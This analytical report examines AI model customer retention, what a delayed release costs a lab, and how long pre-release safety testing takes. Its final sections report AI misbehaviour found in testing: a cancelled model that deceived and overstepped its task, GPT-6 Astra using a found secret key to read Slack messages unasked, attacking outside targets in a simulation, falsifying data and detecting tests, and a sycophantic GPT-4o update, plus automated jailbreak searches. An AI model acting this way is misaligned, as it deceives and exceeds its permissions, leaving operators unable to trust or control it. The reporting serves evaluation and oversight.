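If users left at a steady rate, 40% retention at month five would mean losing about 17% of the remaining users every month. Retention of 8% would mean losing about 40% a month, so half the cohort would be gone in six weeks. That happens to match the half-life Vercel reports for models on its gateway. Real cohorts usually lose many users in the first month, after a quick trial, and fewer later, so the steady rate is only a rough guide.

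The glass slipper is a plausible explanation for why early cohorts stay, but the data can't prove it. People who try a model in its first month may be more committed developers who would have stayed with any model that worked, while later cohorts probably include more casual users. A request log shows who stayed, but not why, or whether they had a task that earlier models couldn't do.

A model can also lose users while its maker keeps them as customers. A developer who upgrades from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 leaves Sonnet 4's cohort but still pays Anthropic. On Ramp, OpenAI and Anthropic each lost 4% of their business customers a month. At that rate, 82% would remain after five months, twice the retention of the best model cohorts. The two samples are very different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users who drop a model stay with its maker.

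Early in the study period, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together processed more than half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. By late 2025, no single open-weight model processed more than a quarter. DeepSeek was still the largest open-weight lab over the whole period, with 14.4 trillion tokens, compared with 5.6 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen and 0.9 trillion for Moonshot. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute its lead to successive releases, and found that open-weight models that stopped improving tended to lose share.

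This is limited evidence about large companies. OpenRouter's customers can change models much more easily than a bank can, so a bank's retention is probably higher. A startup that outgrows OpenRouter and signs a contract directly with Anthropic would look like a lost user even if it kept the same model. The study also counts users, but one company's account may cover hundreds of employees and several applications. Five months is short for a firm that signs annual contracts. The finding that early users stay longest may well hold for large companies too, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

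### How long a lab leads among customers

From the start of December 2025 to the end of October 2026, the top model on Epoch's index changed seven times and the top lab changed three times. The leader in Ramp's adoption share changed once, in April, when Anthropic passed OpenAI.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption share on Ramp, April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
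| Adoption share on Ramp, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Share of enterprise API spending, Menlo 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Share of enterprise API spending, Menlo 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic's lead on Ramp doubled from 2.1 points in April to 4.2 in October, although OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's index for about half that time. Both labs gained customers, since many businesses pay both.

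The months before April are even harder to explain by capability rankings. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026. During those months, Anthropic's adoption share doubled and OpenAI's fell. Perhaps few businesses used OpenAI's expensive Pro versions, which held first place for much of that time, but OpenAI's other models outscored Anthropic's throughout.

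Menlo Ventures sums up its 2026 survey with the phrase "money follows capability". The survey found that the frontier labs' share of all enterprise AI spending rose from 50% to 69% in a year. That supports the claim for the frontier labs as a group, but it doesn't explain how those labs rank against each other. Gemini 3 Pro put Google first on Epoch's index for 23 days in late 2025, but Google's share of API spending fell by 12 points.

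Anthropic was first in both of Menlo's surveys, and its lead over OpenAI grew from 13 points to 24. The exact size of the increase is doubtful because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic and changed its survey, but the direction agrees with Ramp's payment data.

Customer shares can still move quickly. Kharazian reports that 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. He attributes the increase to its coding tool and a popular agent, and expects a three-way race. Grok never led Epoch's index in the data up to September, and in August Grok 4.6 was about six points behind Fable 5.

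SpaceXAI's 2.2-point increase is large for a small supplier, but Anthropic gained an average of 4.4 points a month between December and April. At 2.2 points a month, SpaceXAI would need about a year and a half to reach Anthropic's current share. Its growth hasn't visibly reduced the leaders' shares, since Anthropic gained 1.1 points in October and OpenAI's share was flat.

### Staying ahead with overtaken models

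A lab can stay ahead by releasing a model that beats its own current leader. Since GPT-4, first place on Epoch's index has changed 20 times, and nine of those times the new leader came from the same lab as the old one. OpenAI replaced its own leader three times in a row between February and April 2026. Customers of such a lab can keep using the best model just by upgrading.

Even when a rival takes first place, a company can be better off waiting than switching. OpenAI lost the top position five times between February 2024 and September 2026, and regained it after a median of 40 days and a maximum of 86. Replacing a model in a working application often takes weeks, so a company that began switching when OpenAI fell behind could easily have finished after OpenAI was back in front.

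Anthropic won most of its business customers between September 2024 and June 2026, a period of about 21 months when none of its models topped Epoch's index, so waiting doesn't explain its success. The most likely reason is that the index measures general ability, while businesses mostly pay for help with software. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If Anthropic's models were already as good at coding in 2025 as Fable 5.1 was in September 2026, its customers lost little by ignoring the overall ranking.

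Labs also sell tools built on their models. Menlo estimates that the labs' own coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, grew from a $1 billion business to a $24 billion one in a year. A programmer who has learned to use Claude Code, and whose employer has approved it, gets Anthropic's next model in the same tool. A rival needs both a better model and a tool worth learning to win that programmer over.

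These advantages protect a lab when it is a few weeks behind, but not when it falls behind permanently in the work customers pay most for. Google has taken first place on Epoch's index twice since the start of 2025, for 16 and 23 days. Its models had a small share of the coding work that dominates business spending, and neither period in first place gave it a lasting lead among customers.

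## Whether an earlier release earns more money

Google gained few lasting customers from its two short periods in first place, but a lab could still lose money by releasing a finished model late. The usual argument that it does has four steps:

1. Customers move soon after a release.
2. The money that moves with them is large.
3. A lead lasts only a few weeks, so every week of it counts.
4. Delaying a release is therefore expensive.

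The first step is true mainly of upgrades. Customers often adopt a new model within a month if it costs about as much as the old one, but most of them already pay the lab that made it. In Ramp's data for the summer of 2026, Anthropic's adoption share rose from 41% in May to almost 44% in July, and OpenAI's rose from 39% to about 40%, so both labs were gaining customers as more businesses paid for AI. TechCentral.ie, which cites these figures, concludes that companies regularly change supplier in response to the latest release, but the figures don't show this.

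A launch that clearly brings in money doesn't prove that an earlier launch would have brought in more. Hammond links OpenAI's 35% jump in revenue last summer to GPT-5.6, which came out in July. If OpenAI had released the model in August, it might have had much the same jump a month later. The delay would have lost OpenAI a month of extra income, plus the later spending of any customers who chose another lab in the meantime and stayed there.

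### How much money can move

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). That is about $1.3 billion a week, so a rival that took 1% of it would gain $13 million a week. The second step of the argument, that an earlier release earns more money, is therefore plausible even if the release shifts very little business.

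Few customers would have to leave to cause a loss of that size. By Ramp's estimate, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. A lab that lost an eighth of those top customers would lose a tenth of its business revenue. In a sample the size of Ramp's, an eighth of the top 1% would be just over 100 companies out of 85,000.

Anthropic has told investors that 6,000 of its customers spend at least $100,000 a year, Hammond reports. In a June analyst note, PitchBook (2026) put enterprise revenue at 80% of Anthropic's total. If those 6,000 customers supplied 80% of the enterprise revenue at July's rate, they would pay about $7 million a year each, and 75 of them would bring in $10 million a week.

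Some customers are much bigger than that. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites an AI consultant who described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If one such customer corrected its mistake, Anthropic's revenue would fall by more than most rival launches could reduce it.

The biggest spenders are similar firms, many of them technical, and their spending tends to rise and fall together. If their engineers decide in the same week that a rival's model is better, a lab could quickly lose a lot of income. But these firms can also switch back more easily than most, and Ramp hasn't published figures on how often they do.

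Releasing a new Claude model a month earlier wouldn't keep customers who leave because Claude costs too much, unless the new model was also cheaper. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential".

### What a short lead is worth

Since GPT-4, the leading model on Epoch's index has typically stayed in front for about seven weeks. If a lab expects its next model to lead for seven weeks, until a rival's release on a fixed date, four more weeks of testing would cut that lead to three. The income from those four weeks is the same income the lab loses by being late, so it should be counted only once and not as a separate reason to hurry.

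Short leads also limit the damage, since many companies do better to wait a few weeks for their supplier's next model than to switch.

*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) makes the best case that staying ahead earns a lab more money. Anthropic and OpenAI have a median release cycle of eight weeks, while open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so by the time an open model catches up, the labs have released something better. On OpenRouter, the average token from a closed model cost 4.3 times as much as one from an open model in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. Nicolas takes this as proof that buyers pay more for whichever models are ahead.

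The premium for closed models grew as a ratio but shrank in dollars. In January, a million tokens cost an average of $1.21 on closed models and $0.28 on open ones, a difference of $0.93. By October, the prices were $0.52 and $0.084, a difference of about $0.44. These averages mix top models with much cheaper ones, so they don't measure what a lab earns by releasing its flagship a month sooner. A closed model released four weeks late would still be about three months ahead of the open ones, so a delay of that length matters mostly in competition between the leading closed labs.

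### What a delay costs

A simple formula separates the income that a lab loses during a delay from the income it loses afterward:

loss = R × d + k × R × H

R is the weekly income a lab loses to a rival because its new model isn't on sale, and d is the number of weeks of delay. After the lab releases the model, a fraction k of that weekly income stays with the rival for H more weeks.

Suppose R is $10 million a week and the lab delays its model by four weeks. If every customer comes back on release day, k is zero and the lab loses 10 × 4, or $40 million. If 40% of the income instead stays with the rival for another 20 weeks, the lab loses a further 0.4 × 10 × 20, or $80 million. The total loss is then $120 million, two-thirds of it after the release.

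Customers who can switch models in a day raise R, because more of them leave during the delay. But they can return just as easily, which lowers k and probably H. The examples below are invented, and each assumes a four-week delay.

| Customers | R, per week | k | H, in weeks | Lost before release | Lost after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All return at once | $10 million | 0 | – | $40 million | $0 | **$40 million** |
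| Some stay away | $10 million | 0.4 | 20 | $40 million | $80 million | **$120 million** |
| Very mobile | $20 million | 0.1 | 10 | $80 million | $20 million | **$100 million** |
| Slow to move | $5 million | 0.8 | 40 | $20 million | $160 million | **$180 million** |

A delay costs the lab the most when customers switch slowly, even though only a quarter as much income moves away each week as when they switch very quickly. Fast migration therefore doesn't by itself make a delay more expensive.

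An earlier release can still earn more money. The loss from a delay can be written as R × (d + k × H), where the part in brackets is the effective number of weeks of income lost, which is 12 in the second row. If mobility doubles R, the delay costs less only if those 12 weeks fall to fewer than six. Where nearly all customers would have returned anyway, a higher R increases the loss.

Being first matters most where customers stay with their choice. A company may keep its first AI subscription for years. A company like Harvey that has trained its own product on top of a model may also stay, as may a programmer who has learned one lab's coding tool. Developers on a gateway switch most easily. Their usage shifts most sharply after a launch, but a late lab can win them back on the day it releases.

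Customers who stay also tend to spend more over time. In June, before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%. At that rate, a group of customers who paid $100 in one year would pay $140 in the next, even though some of them had left. If a lost customer's spending grows that fast at a rival, the loss over the first full year is about 19% higher than the formula gives.

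The formula also treats R as constant, but customers are more likely to leave gradually. Suppose a delay costs $4 million in the first week, $8 million in the second, $12 million in the third and $16 million in the fourth. A four-week delay still costs the lab $40 million before release, but by then $16 million a week is going to the rival. With k at 0.4 and H at 20, the loss after release is $128 million, for a total of $168 million. A one-week delay would cost $36 million, less than a quarter as much. If customers leave this way, the first extra week of testing costs the least.

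The lost profit would be smaller than these revenue losses, because a lab that serves fewer requests also spends less on computing. Nicolas cites analyses of Anthropic's accounts that put its gross margin between 65% and 85%, depending on how they treat payments to cloud partners and the cost of free users. At those margins, losing $120 million of revenue would mean losing $78 million to $102 million of gross profit.

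A delay can save money too. For a lab that would lose $3 billion from a serious failure after release, four weeks of tests costing $120 million pay for themselves if they cut the chance of that failure by at least four percentage points. Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to insure itself fully against the worst cases. It warns in its stock market filing that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

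### What Anthropic tells investors

A US company must file a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors would therefore have a legal basis for accepting a $120 million loss to test a model for longer.

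Outside stockholders would find it hard to stop Anthropic from delaying a release. The founders will jointly control a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can appoint most of the board. But the founders and the trust may not use their power to accept a delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a sound governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

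Anthropic could easily pay for a delay of this size. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, about a thousand times the loss in the second row of the table. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so its revenue needs to keep growing for years. A lasting loss of customers would hurt that growth much more than a month's lost income. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, so it has less profit to absorb such a loss than it had in the spring.

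The filing gives investors a reason for speed that has little to do with customers. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models do more and more of the building of their successors. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But a lab can use a new model in its own research before selling it, so delaying the public release by a month needn't slow that research unless the lab also waits for the safety tests before using the model internally.

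Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic warns investors that it could lose customers, but the cases it cites are political. Nolan's article on the risk factors reports that customers may delay or skip purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the government could restrict other models as it did Fable 5.

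Analysts who advise investors don't necessarily reward early release. PitchBook scores Anthropic on capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence in computing, governance and the durability of its advantages. Revenue quality has the most weight, and Anthropic scores 9.2 out of 10 on it, largely because its customers stay and spend more. Releasing models sooner could affect that score only indirectly.

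### Three weeks without Fable 5

Weak demand did not cause either of the recent delays at leading labs, so both are useful tests. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. By 15 June, less than a week after the launch, Anthropic was due to meet Commerce officials, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding that the government reverse its decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). The government then lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

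Hammond reports that Anthropic's growth weakened in June, largely because of the restrictions, and then recovered. Its annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. He gives no figure for June, but steady growth would have put it at about $55 billion. If it had stayed at $47 billion, Anthropic would have earned roughly $700 million less that month than with steady growth. That is roughly the most it could have lost, unless revenue fell.

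A second estimate of the lost revenue uses Fable 5's later sales. In Ramp's first figures, the model made up 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. Applied to all of Anthropic's July revenue, that would be about $140 million a week, or $430 million over three weeks. But customers could run the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price per token. If they all did, Anthropic lost half of that revenue, about $215 million. Even that may be too high, since Ramp believes the model's true share was lower than in its sample.

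Few customers seem to have left for good. Daily use of Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway was back at its old level almost as soon as the model returned, and Anthropic's adoption share on Ramp rose in June. This suggests that k in the formula was probably close to zero.

Other delays could be worse for a lab than the interruption to Fable 5. The model had been on sale for only a few days, so hardly any customers had built products on it, and those who lost access could fall back on another good Anthropic model. If OpenAI had released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in mid-June instead of July, some of Fable 5's new users might have tried it and stayed. Customers could also blame the government for the interruption, but they might be less patient with a lab that kept postponing its own releases.

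The recovery didn't last through the summer, although Fable 5 was back on sale. If July's revenue was one-twelfth of $65 billion, or $5.4 billion, August and September together brought in about $11.4 billion. That averages $5.7 billion a month, only about 5% more than in July. The increase would be larger if the July figure describes only the end of the month, but growth still appears to have slowed sharply.

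That quarter was weak for Anthropic even though it also released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz attributes the weakness to Fable's data retention rules, customers' dislike of recent Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that demand dips in summer. Ramp's lead economist told Hammond that OpenAI gained because its newest model was so good and Fable had underperformed. The quality of the models and the terms of use seem to have mattered more that summer than a few weeks' difference in release dates.

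### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision and for pausing work on other models over similar concerns, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide.

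Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The behavior that made it fail the safety tests would also have made it risky for businesses to use. A company that gives an agent access to its customer records needs to know that the agent will stay within its task and report truthfully what it did. OpenAI may therefore have given up less income by canceling it than it would have by holding back a model that was merely unfinished.

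The wait was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out, depending on the planned date in October. The gap after GPT-6 Astra was about ten weeks, and Nicolas gives a median of eight. If the missing model had cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue in each week of the wait, the loss before release would have been between $15 million and $54 million.

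Kharazian reports that businesses' spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1% from September to October, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. The average price of tokens across all labs fell by 21% over the month. If OpenAI's prices fell by as much, its customers used about 29% more tokens.

Its adoption share is less encouraging. It rose by 1.1 points in September but was flat in October, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI both gained customers. A new flagship might have attracted more first-time customers, though one flat month could have other causes.

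Even if the delay explains the whole difference, it may have involved little money. Another 1.1 percentage points would have been about 935 of the businesses on Ramp. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. If each of the 935 had 50 employees and spent at that rate, together they would have spent about $760,000 on AI that month. Two firms of the same size spending $10,200 per employee, the median for the top 1%, would have spent more than $1 million.

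OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp dropped sharply in the four weeks after 25 September, just when customers might have expected GPT-6.1. But its share of tokens fell much less, so cheaper tokens probably explain most of the drop. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, and customers who moved routine work from Astra to them would probably have paid less per token.

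The October data can't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. Google and Anthropic both released new models that month, and Anthropic cut its prices, so OpenAI's results would have changed even if it had kept to its schedule. The data also end before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so they don't show whether customers who left during the delay came back.

OpenAI also made its decision when GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and first on Epoch's index, so most customers had a good reason to stay. A lab whose best model had already fallen behind could lose much more from an equally long delay.

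## How long safety testing before release takes, and whether it has been cut

How much a lab loses by delaying a release for testing depends on how many weeks the tests take. Labs describe their tests in a system card, a safety report usually published with the model, but few cards give the length of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes each kind of test and gives the number of days one outside tester had.

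### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. The company introduced these checks after an accident that summer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

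Other tests measured dangerous abilities. OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules for testing and safeguarding models, defines two danger levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI compared Astra with human experts on four sets of questions about laboratory work. Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, above the 31% threshold based on virologists' scores. It passed the threshold on three of the four sets, so OpenAI treated it as High. It scored below the threshold on all four of the harder tests for Critical.

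OpenAI tested Astra's cybersecurity abilities with automated challenges and by letting it look for unknown flaws in widely used software. Experts supervised the trial but could not give the model advice. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official version. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

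To estimate how often Astra would misbehave at work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

OpenAI also tested its own safeguards with other models that search for jailbreaks automatically. These models found several, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private organizations searched too and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

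Staff then put the evidence on safeguards into an internal report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for release.

### Which steps need calendar time

A lab with enough chips can finish some of this work quickly. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is about eight days on 1,000 A100s or 20 hours on 10,000.

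More chips speed up testing much less when each step depends on the one before. In the browser trial, Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once and still needed 41 hours in total. Fixing a weakness takes even longer, because engineers have to understand the problem, change the model or its safeguards, and repeat the tests.

| Step | What sets the pace | Example from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
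| Question sets and automated challenges | Computing power | 322 virology questions |
| Automated attacks on safeguards | Computing power | At least 200,000 GPU-hours |
| Long trials without human help | The model's working time | 29 hours, then 12 more |
| Writing new tests | Staff time | At least two alignment tests written after training |
| Fixing a weakness and retesting | Staff time, then computing power | Protections against newly found jailbreaks |
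| Outside evaluation | The date testers get access | Three days for one tester |
| Laboratory studies with people | Calendar time | OpenAI relied on earlier studies |
| Release decision | Time to review the evidence | Advisory group, then company leaders |

The slowest test is a study of whether people do better at real laboratory work with a model's help. OpenAI relied on earlier studies of this kind, treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and noted that further studies might change that rating. This approach saves a lot of time and is reasonable when the safeguards for the higher rating already exist, as they did here. It would be harder at the Critical level in biology, because OpenAI is still working out which safeguards a model at that level would need.

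### Why the testing window is hard to observe

The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release. Outsiders seldom know when it begins. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI staff had therefore begun testing some version of Astra at least 16 days before its launch on 3 September, but that version may have been far from final.

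The end of the window can also be unclear, because some models are released in stages. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses, so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. The Next Web (2026) describes a smaller first group of selected organizations, with ChatGPT subscribers due to follow within days. GPT-5.6 had a more gradual start. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger that release, with access approved customer by customer.

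Two testers given the same amount of time may also get very different amounts of work done, for example if one has 20 staff and the other three, or if only one can read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Labs also use the time before a launch for purposes other than safety testing. Anthropic, for instance, gave some customers early access to Fable 5, and they ran their own tests of how useful it was.

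### History: complaints from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts helped test it. Critics who say later testing was rushed usually compare it with GPT-4's.

The next major dispute was over GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term safety, resigned that week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but the company had not cut corners on safety. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

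After speaking to eight people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to a summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

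OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 a few days later. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can work on their own, reported that it had received an earlier version about three weeks before the release. It called this a relatively short time and expected that more work would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. OpenAI gave different testers different amounts of time, so METR's account is consistent with the Financial Times report, but it shows that not every tester had only days.

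Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not report its safety tests until 16 April, 22 days later, when it published the model card (its name for a system card). Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Until the card came out, people were using the model and outsiders could not check what Google had tested.

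On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no specific test for this behavior, known as sycophancy, but promised to add one and to treat sycophancy as a reason to stop a launch. Another month of the same tests might not have caught the problem, but acting on the expert testers' concerns would have.

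### How long outside testers had in 2026

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at one setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given the limited time and the model's suspicion, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

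The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had limited time with Astra, though OpenAI doesn't say how many days. The institute set the model difficult security exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more clearly. When OpenAI released the model, the institute was still investigating whether Astra had acted this way because it knew the targets were simulated. It also hadn't been able to finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent.

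SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives much more precise dates. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. One version of the model, with an outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused dangerous requests on one of SecureBio's tests, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them in a similar setup. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every request on that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the updated model on 17 November.

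SecureBio's testing window, as usually defined, was 22 days. But it had access to the safeguards planned for launch on only 11 of those days, and it finished its report in seven days. If it had been given only three days, as Apollo was, it might have found the problem but could hardly have checked the fix. Customers would still have had some protection, because every version with the full safeguards refused the requests throughout.

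The table includes reported times for OpenAI's own staff where these were part of a dispute.

| Model | Released | Who tested | Time before release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Staff and outside experts | 6 months | With the model |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team | 1 week | 87 days later |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | About 21 days, earlier version | With the model |
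| o3 | April 2025 | Some other testers | Less than 7 days | With the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | With the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited" | With the model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | With the model |

These figures show that outside testers now work in days or weeks, and that testing time can vary sevenfold between two OpenAI releases less than three months apart. They can't show a steady decline, because they all come from one lab and cover different kinds of work, such as a deception test in September and a biology test in November 2026.

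Labs now usually publish a system card when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, and Anthropic referred readers to Fable 5's card in its launch announcement. But OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, published with the release in March 2026, didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that led Epoch's index for seven weeks.

Some cards that appeared on time later needed correcting. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests didn't prove the model reliable in other settings. Later that month, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. Anthropic also corrected its card for Fable 5, which had described a scoring change that the published results didn't yet include. These errors are small, but they suggest that staff finished the cards in a hurry.

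### Time between releases

If labs release models more often, they have less time to test each one unless the testing periods overlap. This table gives the average number of days between successive flagship models.

| Lab and period | Models counted | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 213 days |
| OpenAI, December 2024 to August 2025 | o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 | 82 days |
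| OpenAI, December 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 44 days |
| OpenAI, April to November 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 69 days |
| Anthropic, June to November 2026 | Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | 77 days |

The averages depend on which models count as flagships. If GPT-5.1 is included, for example, OpenAI was already releasing flagships about a month apart in late 2025. But the increase in release frequency is too large to depend on such choices. OpenAI released flagships nearly five times as often in early 2026 as in the year after GPT-4.

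Six months of testing, as GPT-4 had, would be very difficult to fit into this schedule. For GPT-6 Astra, testing would have had to start in early March 2026, when OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4. The 22 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra were already 29% of the time since the previous flagship's release.

OpenAI's releases have slowed since April, from one every 44 days to one every 69 days. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra explains part of the slowdown, and the government's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 may also have contributed.

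### Less testing, faster testing or smaller updates

A shorter window could mean that labs test less. Apollo and the UK institute both report that time limits on their testing of Astra weakened their conclusions, which supports this for outside evaluation but doesn't show that OpenAI's own testing shrank. OpenAI ran tests on Astra that didn't exist in 2023, including the replayed coding tasks, and made some of them harder because older ones had become too easy.

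OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automation lets it do the same work in less time. The Astra card supports this for jailbreak searches. The people running these automated attacks could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which ordinary attackers can't, so they could learn more from each attempt.

Automation is much weaker evidence where the problem is knowing what to test. OpenAI's automated tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. Running more tests also helps little if a model increasingly recognizes them as tests, as Apollo found with Astra. Staff then have to spend time designing a more convincing test.

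A lab might also need less time because its new model is only a small update. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical biological abilities on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier tests. This is a sensible way to save time, since a model that is worse at basic laboratory questions is unlikely to design a new pathogen.

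*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Mowshowitz skipped many results in the GPT-6.2 card because they "look exactly the way you would expect". SecureBio likewise found no clear jump in biological ability between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

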